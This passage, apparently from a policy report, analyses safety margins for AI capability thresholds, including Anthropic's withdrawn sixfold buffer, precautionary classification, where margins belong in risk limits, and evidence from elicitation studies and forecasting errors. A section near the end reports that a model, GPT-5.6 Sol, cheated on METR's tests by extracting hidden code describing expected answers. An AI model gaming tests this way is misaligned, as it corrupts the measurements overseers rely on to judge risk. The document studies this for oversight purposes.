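This remaining factor also had to cover tests that underestimate a model. A half-trained model may do worse on a test than it would after its final training, and testers may miss some of what a model can do. If a model with 198 units performs like one with 99, it passes, and the next compute-based test comes at 792, beyond the danger point. A twofold error is therefore enough to use up the buffer, unless the three-monthly test catches it. Anthropic allowed for part of this problem separately, by counting a model as dangerous if extra training costing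 less than 1% of the original would make it so.

If a test triggered before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test had triggered too early, leaving a buffer larger than sixfold, Anthropic could resume training after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

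This was close to an engineer's safety factor, because the trigger and the danger point were measured in the same unit and Anthropic had a reason for choosing a number above 4. But nobody had built a model at the danger point, so Anthropic had to predict it from weaker models, and nobody knew whether it was at 600 units, 300 or 3,000.

### How the number disappeared

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. On its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company adds that it had never explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with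 scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later.

Anthropic was reasonable to withdraw its sixfold buffer, since it couldn't verify the number. Toxicologists still use a factor of 100 that began with little evidence, but they divide a known dose by it, so they don't need to know what dose harms people. Using a sixfold buffer requires knowing where the danger is. The rule about testing after a fourfold rise is more like the toxicologists' factor because it starts from an already tested model. Anthropic kept that rule until 2026.

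| Version | When Anthropic assesses a model | Stated distance from the threshold | If a model may be too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Six times in effective compute | Pause training unless protections are ready |
| 2025 | After a fourfold rise, or six months of other improvements | "Sufficiently" far below | Act as though it has passed the threshold |
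| 2026 | In a report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | No figure | Analyse the risk and justify the decision in the report |

The longer interval also dates from October 2024. Anthropic had completed its latest tests three days late, and some had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company concluded that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Better tests reduce the error that a margin has to cover, but a longer interval between tests gives the model more time to improve.

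Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included an unquantified margin. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if other people improved it with widely available techniques. This allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model, or customers would train it further, in the months after the tests. If a model was just below the threshold, a senior officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold.

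For AI research, the 2025 policy set the threshold at a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and used an easier test as an early warning. If a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, the company considered it below the threshold. The gap between the two abilities also works as a buffer, although nobody can express it as a ratio.

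The February 2026 rewrite removed the compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and separately analyses any new public model significantly more capable than those already covered. A calendar-based schedule allows more change between reports when progress is faster. The policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months. If the rate of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months. Six months' growth would then exceed the entire old buffer, and the separate analyses would matter more than the regular reports.

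Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do near a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it may still pause in others. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument about how to respond to a threshold may be right, but it doesn't make a model near one any safer.

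Anthropic also changed its thresholds by revising its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the definition has been hard to make precise. Its policy mentions that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. These could partly replace the old buffer, but any margin below the main threshold would change whenever the company redefined that threshold.

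### Treating a model as over the threshold

If a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it can apply the stricter safeguards. This *precautionary classification* works like a default margin, because the developer needs evidence to avoid the safeguards.

METR lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as models whose developers took a precautionary approach to biological weapons in 2025. In announcing its rewritten framework, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists later versions from April 2025 for OpenAI and September 2025 for Google DeepMind.

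The size of this margin follows from the limits of the test, so nobody has to choose it. Suppose a written test of laboratory knowledge can show that a model is harmless if it scores below 80%, but cannot separate harmless models from dangerous ones above that score. The developer therefore adds safeguards at 80%, although the real danger may begin with a much more capable model. A better test might remain informative at higher levels of ability, which would let the developer wait longer. As with a fishing buffer, the margin is larger when the evidence is poorer.

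Anthropic describes its experience with biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the end, so even a reassuring result might come too late to justify removing the safeguards from the newest model.

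The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but its uncertainty about whether a model had reached one weakened the case. A government that hears only that a model *may* have crossed a threshold can't tell whether that is barely possible or very likely.

Precaution is also easier when the safeguards don't burden the developer too much. Anthropic introduced its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 and reports that the burden on its operations was reasonable. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous content.

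On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It still decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Under a strict reading of the 2025 policy, this much doubt might have been enough to treat the model as over it. In the company's defence, it hadn't said that ruling out the threshold was impossible, and it published a report on whether the model might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the threshold would have required. An outsider can't determine whether the doubt was too great, because the policy gave no acceptable probability of being wrong, such as the 5% that ICES uses for fish stocks.

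Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. One of its reasons was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards at higher levels. Under the old rule, doubt about whether a higher level applied would have been enough to require its safeguards. A developer has more reason to resolve doubt in its own favor when caution might stop its work altogether.

Treating a model as over one threshold doesn't show that it is below the next. The 2025 policy therefore required a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need even stronger safeguards. The EU Code has a similar effect because it requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a developer always has another level to rule out.

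### METR's presumption

METR turns the three 2025 decisions into a general rule. If another model does about as well on tests related to biological weapons as the three models in those decisions, its developer presumes that it has reached the same tier. Later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much a model actually helps people, can overturn the presumption.

Under this rule, a new developer doesn't have to decide what score is dangerous, and an outsider with access to the models can run the same tests and compare the results. But the rule relies on the judgement of three companies, much as the American building codes took their targets from older buildings. If the companies acted far too early, every developer that follows the rule will too, and if they acted too late, following the rule won't reveal the mistake. The presumption also has no buffer, so a model that scores slightly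 below the three companies' models might overtake them after a small improvement in how people use it.

### What could a third party check?

In each case, the developer chooses the margin and decides whether it is large enough. Outsiders can check some parts of that decision much more easily than others.

| What the developer claims | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| It tested the model on schedule | Dates and training records |
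| Its testers brought out the most the model can do | Test records, and access to the model without safeguards |
| The model does less well than one already treated as dangerous | Both models' scores on the same tests |
| The model is far enough below the threshold | A way to measure the distance to a level of danger that nobody has observed |

Anthropic's 2024 review found that the tests were three days late and that some of them hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. An auditor could have found the delay by checking dates, but would have had to understand what each test could show to find the design problem.

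Under Anthropic's current policy, outside checks mostly cover procedures. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes". Outside experts must examine the reasoning in a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. An oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Otherwise outsiders must rely on the published version, although at least 200 employees see the full one.

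Anthropic might state a margin somewhere other than its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a California law, and it says that it handles the EU's requirements through public documents, including that framework. The lack of a figure in the policy therefore doesn't show what Anthropic tells the EU's AI Office.

The AI Office should be able to check more than the public can. Under the European Commission's Code, it receives the full framework and all the relevant test results, with an explanation of how the testers brought out the model's abilities. It also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and can ask for more. Developers must normally give some independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so they can try to draw out more of its abilities than the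 developer did.

These checks would be more useful if the developer stated its margin as a number. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and the developer reports that its margin allows for a true score of up to 70%. If an evaluator later gets 75% from the same model, the margin was too small, and the AI Office can ask for a larger one next time. If the developer had written only that its margin was appropriate, it would be harder to show from the same result that the margin was too small. The stated number is useful even if the developer can't prove that it is exactly right. The Code also tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A record of how earlier estimates compared with later results would give them a basis for choosing the number, as repeated assessments of the same fish stocks did for Ralston and colleagues.

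## Where should a margin be applied in an AI risk limit?

A developer that states its margin as a number still has to decide what to apply it to. There are several steps between the risk that people accept and the decision to release a model. In the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, a regulator or developer first sets a risk limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an AI model helps someone kill many people. It then builds a *risk model*, which traces the routes from the AI's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each one is. It uses the risk model to estimate how capable the AI would have to be for the risk to reach the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

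The developer then tests the AI. If it is past the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, estimates how much risk remains and decides whether to release it. The developer tests it again later, because the AI or the ways people use it may have improved. A margin can go in six places in this process.

| Where the margin goes | Uncertainty it covers | Who controls it | What an outsider can check |
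|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | Dangers the estimate leaves out, and how cautious society wants to be | Ideally a regulator, otherwise the developer | The number, if someone publishes it |
| Risk estimate | How many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do | The developer and the experts it consults | The assumptions, by making a second estimate |
| Capability threshold | How much a given ability adds to the risk | The developer, or a shared standard | The stated level, but not easily whether it is low enough |
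| Test score | Small samples and under-elicitation | The testers | The score, by repeating the test on the same model |
| Credit for safeguards | Ways around the safeguards, stolen accounts and theft of the model | The developer | Little, without internal records and permission to attack the safeguards |
| Time between tests | Progress since the last test | The developer | The dates, but not easily the speed of progress |

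The EU Code's three sources of uncertainty fall within the last five rows. The developer controls most of these margins, whereas in nuclear power the regulator controls the margin above the temperature limit and the operator controls the margin below it.

### Counting the same doubt twice

As an invented example, suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer's median estimate of the risk is 2 in 100,000, but the 95th percentile is 4 in 10,000, so there is a 5% chance that the risk is higher.

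If the regulator compares the median with the limit, without a margin, the AI passes. If it divides the limit by ten, the median is twice the new limit and the AI fails. If it keeps the original limit but compares it with the 95th percentile, the AI fails by a factor of four. If it does both, the AI fails by a factor of 40. But if the regulator chose both margins because the estimate is uncertain, it has counted the same uncertainty twice.

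The table shows how strict each rule is for an estimate with this much uncertainty, assuming a lognormal distribution. The last column gives the chance that an AI's true risk is above the original limit if it only just passes.

| Rule | Highest median that passes | Chance that the risk is above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median below the limit | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Median below a tenth of the limit | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
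| 95th percentile below the limit | 1 in 200,000 | 5% |
| 95th percentile below a tenth of the limit | 1 in 2 million | 0.2% |

A regulator might have good reasons to accept only a 0.2% chance of being wrong. But it could then ask for the 99.8th percentile, and everyone would know what standard it was applying.

The factor of ten also gives more protection when the risk estimate is less uncertain. If the 95th percentile were only three times the median, an AI that barely passed the second rule would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of being above the original limit, instead of 1 in 10.

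Using the median also affects the decision. The mean of this estimate is about 1.05 in 10,000, because a few very high possible values raise it. A regulator that used the mean, which is the expected risk, would narrowly reject the AI even with no margin.

Two margins are reasonable if they cover different things. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit as a "margin of safety", with a larger margin where the harm is serious and irreversible. For example, the Dutch nuclear industry's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents that kill 100, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The extra caution reflects how people feel about large accidents, and it would still apply if the risk estimate were perfect.

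A stricter limit could also cover routes to harm that the risk model omits. The model will probably omit many, since Koessler and colleagues advise developers to begin with a few key scenarios. A percentile of the estimate doesn't cover these routes, because the estimate doesn't include them.

### Converting a margin in risk into a margin in capability

A tenfold margin in risk usually isn't a tenfold margin in capability. If risk rises tenfold each time capability doubles, a developer that wants a tenfold margin in risk has to act at half the dangerous level of capability. More generally, if risk is proportional to capability raised to the power *k*, then

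capability margin = (risk margin)^(1/k)

If doubling capability multiplies risk by ten, *k* is about 3.3. The last column of the table converts in the other direction, from a sixfold margin in capability to a margin in risk.

| Rise in risk when capability doubles | Capability margin needed for a tenfold margin in risk | Risk margin from a sixfold margin in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 6 |
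| 4 times | 3.2 | 36 |
| 10 times | 2 | about 385 |

If effective compute is a fair measure of capability, the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 could have been anything from a modest to an enormous margin in risk, depending on how risk rises with capability. The rise may not be smooth. If an attack has five steps and an AI can help with four, learning to help with the fifth might raise the risk far more than learning the other four did.

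*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from UC Berkeley, puts the margin in the capability threshold. It advises developers to stay well below the level of a human expert, for example by acting when an AI is halfway there, especially if they plan to release the AI's weights for anyone to download. A developer can't withdraw an AI once people have copies. If "halfway" means half the capability, the margin in risk would be twofold in the first row of the table and tenfold in the last. But an AI that gets half an expert's score on a test may not have half the expert's ability.

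The Berkeley recommendations advise developers to act when an AI causes a "substantial" increase in risk instead of waiting for a "severe" one. They define "substantial" as greater than detectable. This definition is clearer than most, but what researchers can detect depends on the size of their study. A small trial might detect nothing smaller than a doubling of people's success rate, while a large one might detect a 10% rise, so the margin would change with the number of volunteers.

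Some capability thresholds may already include a margin that nobody has measured. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. If few people want to cause the harm, or society is well defended, the resulting threshold may be much stricter than the risk limit requires.

### An attempt to follow the whole chain

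Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose minimum thresholds for all companies to share, because the companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, they estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

and add up ten kinds. They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate how much harm would come from the extra attacks that AI makes possible. For an AI as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with public access, the answer is $67.9 billion a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, although the law counts damage from a single incident. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which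 they say should not be used for release decisions without independent checks.

Their capability threshold uses a test in which an AI tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI could complete the whole attack at all. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

| Share of attempts that complete the attack | Estimated extra harm per year |
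|---|---|
| 0% | $49.9 billion |
| 20% | $55.9 billion |
| 60% | $67.9 billion |

Tripling the success rate from 20% to 60% raises the estimated harm by only about a fifth. Even with no completed attacks, the estimate is about 50 times the $1 billion reference, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simpler crimes that this test doesn't measure. No threshold on the test would therefore bring the estimate below the reference.

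Anterola and colleagues justify their threshold by a visible change in ability, since no AI had completed the attack before 2026. They say the threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. A stricter risk limit therefore wouldn't move it. A margin in the limit protects people only if the later steps depend on the limit. Koessler and colleagues deliberately leave a similar gap between limits and thresholds. They want risk limits to "inform", but not determine, capability thresholds while risk estimates are unreliable, so a company could keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too high.

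### Doubt about a test score

Anterola and colleagues would apply their cyber threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate. The developer would have to act when the lower end was above zero. This rule is meant to prevent a decision from depending on one lucky attempt, but with the kind of interval they chose, a single success is enough to trigger it. For example, one completed attack in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

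The greater danger is a false pass. An AI that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, testers would need to see the AI fail 59 attempts out of 59, using the same calculation as reactor analysts. A rule based on the *upper* end of the interval would require this kind of evidence before the developer could treat its AI as safe.

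More attempts don't help if every attempt underestimates the AI. The test in Anterola et al. has a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI reads and writes. Success rates were still rising at that budget, so an attacker who used more tokens might succeed where the testers failed. Testers could allow for this by using a larger budget than they expect attackers to have.

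For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would resolve doubt in the opposite direction. They would combine experts' estimates of how much an AI helps at each stage, and the developer would have to act if the 90th percentile of the combined estimate was above a set level, such as a doubling of the chance of success. This means a 10% chance of exceeding the level would be enough to require action. The rule can't be used yet because experts haven't produced the necessary estimates for the stages that matter most, which are obtaining materials, preparing a weapon and delivering it.

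The Berkeley recommendations advise researchers to repeat a study with a larger sample if the confidence interval for an AI's effect overlaps the threshold. This works if the true value is well away from the threshold. But in trials of how much Claude Opus 4.5 helped people plan work with dangerous biology, Anthropic measured a 1.97-fold improvement against a warning level of 2. If the interval had been 1.5 to 2.6, four times as many participants would narrow it only to about 1.7 to 2.3, which still includes 2. The developer would still need a rule for what to do in the meantime, such as treating the AI as over the threshold.

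### How much credit to give safeguards

If public access to an AI would cause $67.9 billion of harm a year and the limit is $1 billion, the developer may leave at most

1 / 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of that harm in place, so its safeguards have to prevent 98.5%. Anterola and colleagues guess that giving access only to vetted customers would reduce the harm to about $0.32 billion, or 0.5%, which passes. If a regulator divided the limit by ten, the permitted share would fall to 0.15% and the same safeguards would fail. Here a margin in the risk limit does reach the release decision, by requiring more of the safeguards.

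The regulator could instead leave the limit alone and apply the margin to the safeguards. If it assumed they let through four times as much harm as the developer claimed, the estimate would be $1.28 billion and the AI would also fail. This margin is easier to replace with evidence, since auditors can measure how often false identities pass the checks or how often users get around the monitoring. Anterola and colleagues had no such measurements, so they guessed that vetting would leave only 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled criminals but 9% of the harm from state attackers, who can pose as ordinary customers.

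The Berkeley recommendations go further and say that some thresholds should give no credit for safeguards, because users can too easily trick an AI into ignoring them or remove them with further training. This avoids having to estimate how well the safeguards work, but it also removes one reason for developers to improve them, since better safeguards wouldn't help a developer get below the threshold.

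### Progress between tests

Suppose capability doubles between tests six months apart, and each doubling raises the risk tenfold. A tenfold margin in risk is used up just as the next test begins. If the developer tests every three months instead, a margin of a factor of about 3.2 is enough. More frequent testing can therefore replace part of the margin. The Berkeley recommendations add that powerful AI may become cheaper and easier to obtain between reviews of a threshold, so the risk could rise even if the AI didn't change.

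The developer also has to guess how fast progress will be. Anterola and colleagues set the threshold for automated AI research at five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many tests, and calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times its earlier trend. Three months at five times the usual rate equals 15 months of ordinary progress. A developer that had planned for three months of ordinary progress would have too small a margin before anyone declared the threshold crossed.

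They chose this threshold because it should be acceptable to all three leading companies they studied. By their calculation, OpenAI's rule of five times the usual rate for about three months and Anthropic's rule of twice the rate for a year both give an extra 12 months of progress. They call the result "conservative" because it responds only to progress that has already happened. Toxicologists use the word for limits that err toward protection, but this one errs toward acting late. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors might need to know when the AI became available inside the company.

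### One margin or several?

If a developer adds a factor of 3 in each of the six places, and all six are in units of risk, the factors multiply to 729. Suppose each factor of 3 is the 95th percentile of a lognormal uncertainty with a median of 1. If the six uncertainties are independent, a combined factor of about 15 covers 95% of cases. The combined factor needs to be about 150 if their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, and 729 only if they are completely dependent.

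Errors in different assessments are likely to be somewhat dependent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers missed a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that the safeguards are weaker than they seem. If these errors are independent, there is a 1% chance of both. If the same inexperienced team did both assessments, a mistake in the first might raise the chance of a mistake in the second to 50%, and the chance of both would be 5%.

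A *Bayesian network* can represent this. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends such networks for cyber risks. It criticises yes-or-no thresholds for treating every AI below the line as safe, and recommends probabilities that show how close an AI is to an intolerable risk, though it doesn't propose a particular threshold. With a network, a regulator could choose one percentile of the final risk estimate, which would make the margin visible and avoid counting the same uncertainty twice.

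The calculation still needs a probability for every link, and analysts can disagree greatly about these probabilities. Anterola and colleagues report two estimates of the chance that an attack like the one in their test succeeds. The test gave 60%, but multiplying another study's probabilities for each phase of a ransomware attack gave 8.4%. They leave the difference unresolved. Taking a percentile at the end of the calculation would cover this disagreement only if the analysts had included both figures.

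A developer can also easily undo a single margin in the risk limit. If its risk estimate is the product of five inputs, lowering each by 40% cuts the estimate almost thirteenfold, which more than cancels a tenfold margin. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and ask different people about different steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. Each assessor would then have less control over the total. But if each gave a deliberately cautious value, the caution would compound, so the regulator should ask for each assessor's full range of uncertainty.

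Separate margins are harder to cancel in this way, and better evidence about one uncertainty can shrink its margin without affecting the others. For the same reason, fisheries managers keep one buffer for poor estimates of the stock and another for poor control of the catch. An evaluator can check a margin on a test score by running the test again, even if nobody agrees on the number of potential attackers.

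A regulator could combine the two approaches by putting every uncertainty that analysts can estimate into one calculation, choosing a percentile once, and adding separate margins only for what the calculation leaves out. In the first example, the regulator would compare the 95th percentile estimate, 4 in 10,000, with the original limit, and the AI would fail because the estimate is four times the limit. To justify also dividing the limit by ten, the regulator would have to name a danger missing from the estimate or say that it wanted more than 95% confidence.

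## How large should an AI margin be, and can it be justified?

A regulator that adds a separate margin for what its calculation leaves out still has to choose its size. Toxicologists chose their factors of ten before they had much evidence, but they could later check them by comparing the doses that harmed mice, rats and people. AI developers could similarly measure how much better people get a model to perform after its first tests, and how wrong earlier judgements about AI turned out to be.

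### What people get out of a model later

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a finished model. To compare gains on different tests, it converts each one into a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. In one experiment, researchers taught a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. The model then did better on some tests than GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

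| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | Many tests |
| Letting copies of the model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | More than 10 | A coding test |
| Teaching it to use a web browser | More than 13 | A question-answering test |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best | More than 26 | A maths test |
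| Training on human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 | Following instructions |
| The same training | None | Many other language tests |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many above 20. Anthropic's sixfold buffer, measured in much the same unit, would not have covered many of these gains. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" for this reason.

These figures don't translate directly into a safety factor. The researchers who invented a technique may have tested it where it worked best. The figures also compare an improved model with one that had no help. Testers now use many of these techniques themselves, so a margin only has to cover the ones they miss. But people can also combine techniques. Two tenfold gains would make a hundredfold gain if they multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much of each gain would remain when techniques were combined.

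More recent evidence is more limited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models on a set of software problems with a simple *scaffold* and with the best one available. A scaffold is a program around the model that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest models with a simple scaffold usually did worse than the previous generation with the best one. The gap between simple and best scaffolds later narrowed, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the problems had become too easy to show a difference.

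*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar 2024 finding by METR that better elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than a newer version of the model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that elicitation can help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, which is close to the 2023 range, but it gives no new measurements.

None of this is as useful as the toxicologists' comparison of 61 cancer drugs in animals and patients. An equivalent study would take many released models and compare each one's results in its developer's first tests with the best results anyone got from it a year later. If the later result was less than four times the first for 38 of 40 models, a factor of 4 would have covered 95% of them. The unit matters, because a model that already solves 60% of the problems on a test can't improve fourfold on it.

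Developers don't yet provide the evidence such a study would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer half marks on elicitation because the developer listed good methods but offered no evidence that they matched what an attacker would do.

### Deriving a factor from past mistakes

Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, proposed a more general method in the 1990s. *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* starts with old estimates that had a stated uncertainty and whose true values later became known. He divides each error by the standard deviation the estimator had claimed. If the claims were right and the errors followed a normal distribution, only about 5% of the results would be larger than 2.

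For example, he used the United Nations' 1972 projections of each country's population in 1985. The UN gave low, medium and high figures, and he assumed that the true value had a 68% chance of falling between the low and the high. If the medium projection was 50 million, with a range of 48 to 52 million, the standard deviation was 2 million. A true population of 58 million would then be an error of four standard deviations, which should happen about once in 16,000 projections.

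Large errors were far more common than that. Shlyakhter fitted the errors with a family of curves that differ in a single number, *u*, which is zero if the stated uncertainties were right and grows with the estimators' overconfidence. *u* was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for projections of population and energy use. Experience didn't obviously help. American energy forecasts for 1990 were somewhat more accurate when made in 1987 than in 1983, but analysts had also narrowed their ranges, so errors that were large relative to those ranges were about as common.

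An analyst can then widen the uncertainty range of a new estimate to match the errors in similar past estimates. Shlyakhter applied this to climate models, which predicted between 1.9 and 5.2 °C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A normal distribution gave roughly a 1% chance of more than 5 °C, while a *u* of 1 gave the same chance of more than 10 °C. He wanted policymakers to use the wider distribution by default, and to require a justification from anyone who preferred a more optimistic one.

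The method has a serious weakness for catastrophic risks. Shlyakhter left out the largest errors, which he attributed to using the wrong model altogether, for instance when nobody had foreseen a migration. He excluded 31 of 164 countries and about a quarter of the energy sectors for this reason. The resulting factor protects against ordinary overconfidence, but anyone using the population figures should still expect an extreme error about one time in five. Ralston and colleagues' comparison of old fish stock assessments has a related limit, because the assessments could all be wrong together.

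### What record would AI need?

To use Shlyakhter's method, developers would have to publish estimates that others could later check. A developer might state with 95% confidence that nobody would get more than a certain result from its model within a year. If people exceeded such bounds for 15 of 50 models, the bounds were too low. A regulator would need a record that included the worst misses to calculate how much to raise the bounds so that only 5% would have failed.

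METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, gives a range for the model's ability and concludes that the model is a "low-risk incremental improvement". Someone could later check the range against better tests, but the conclusion about risk is harder to score because it has no probability attached.

Adding a probability wouldn't help much if it was very small. Suppose developers release 100 models, say that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and no catastrophe follows. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100 per model, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophe. The record therefore has to come mostly from things that happen more often, such as test results, successful attacks on safeguards and minor incidents.

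Forecasting tournaments provide some data of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of prediction). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened.

| What AI achieved | Chance the experts gave it | Chance the superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
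| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting contest, from 2021 to 2023, in which results on tests such as MATH also far exceeded most forecasters' expectations. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the results.

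These forecasters clearly underestimated AI, but the data are too few to set a factor. If a forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, an event with a 2.3% chance is two standard deviations above the median, which isn't an extraordinary miss by Shlyakhter's standards. The four results are also related, since better reasoning would raise several of the scores at once. A regulator can't assume that experts always underestimate progress, because forecasters in the same tournament overestimated climate technology. They predicted that machines would capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

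The institute also found no relation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. So a regulator can't yet use that accuracy to decide whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe.

### One model, three measurements

METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain a single measurement can be. METR reports a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

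GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three results for the model, each based on a different way of scoring the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
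| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

The usual method counts cheating as a failure, which may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success may credit the model with work it can't do, although finding hidden answers is itself a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

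Suppose a developer believes a time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous and keeps a tenfold margin by acting at 16 hours. Depending on the scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, which is below the limit for action, 71 hours, which is above it, or 270 hours, which is already past the danger point. The choice of scoring matters more here than whether the margin is fivefold or tenfold. If the developer used the upper end of the uncertainty interval instead of the estimate, even the lowest result would trigger action, because its interval extends to 40 hours.

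METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond others and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, but it means the time-horizon test did little to support the conclusion. METR also cautions against treating its report as formal oversight, because OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

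### How long a margin lasts

A chemical doesn't become more poisonous while toxicologists study it, but each new AI model may be closer to a threshold than the last. If ability doubles every *d* months, a margin of *m* lasts

*d* × log₂(*m*)

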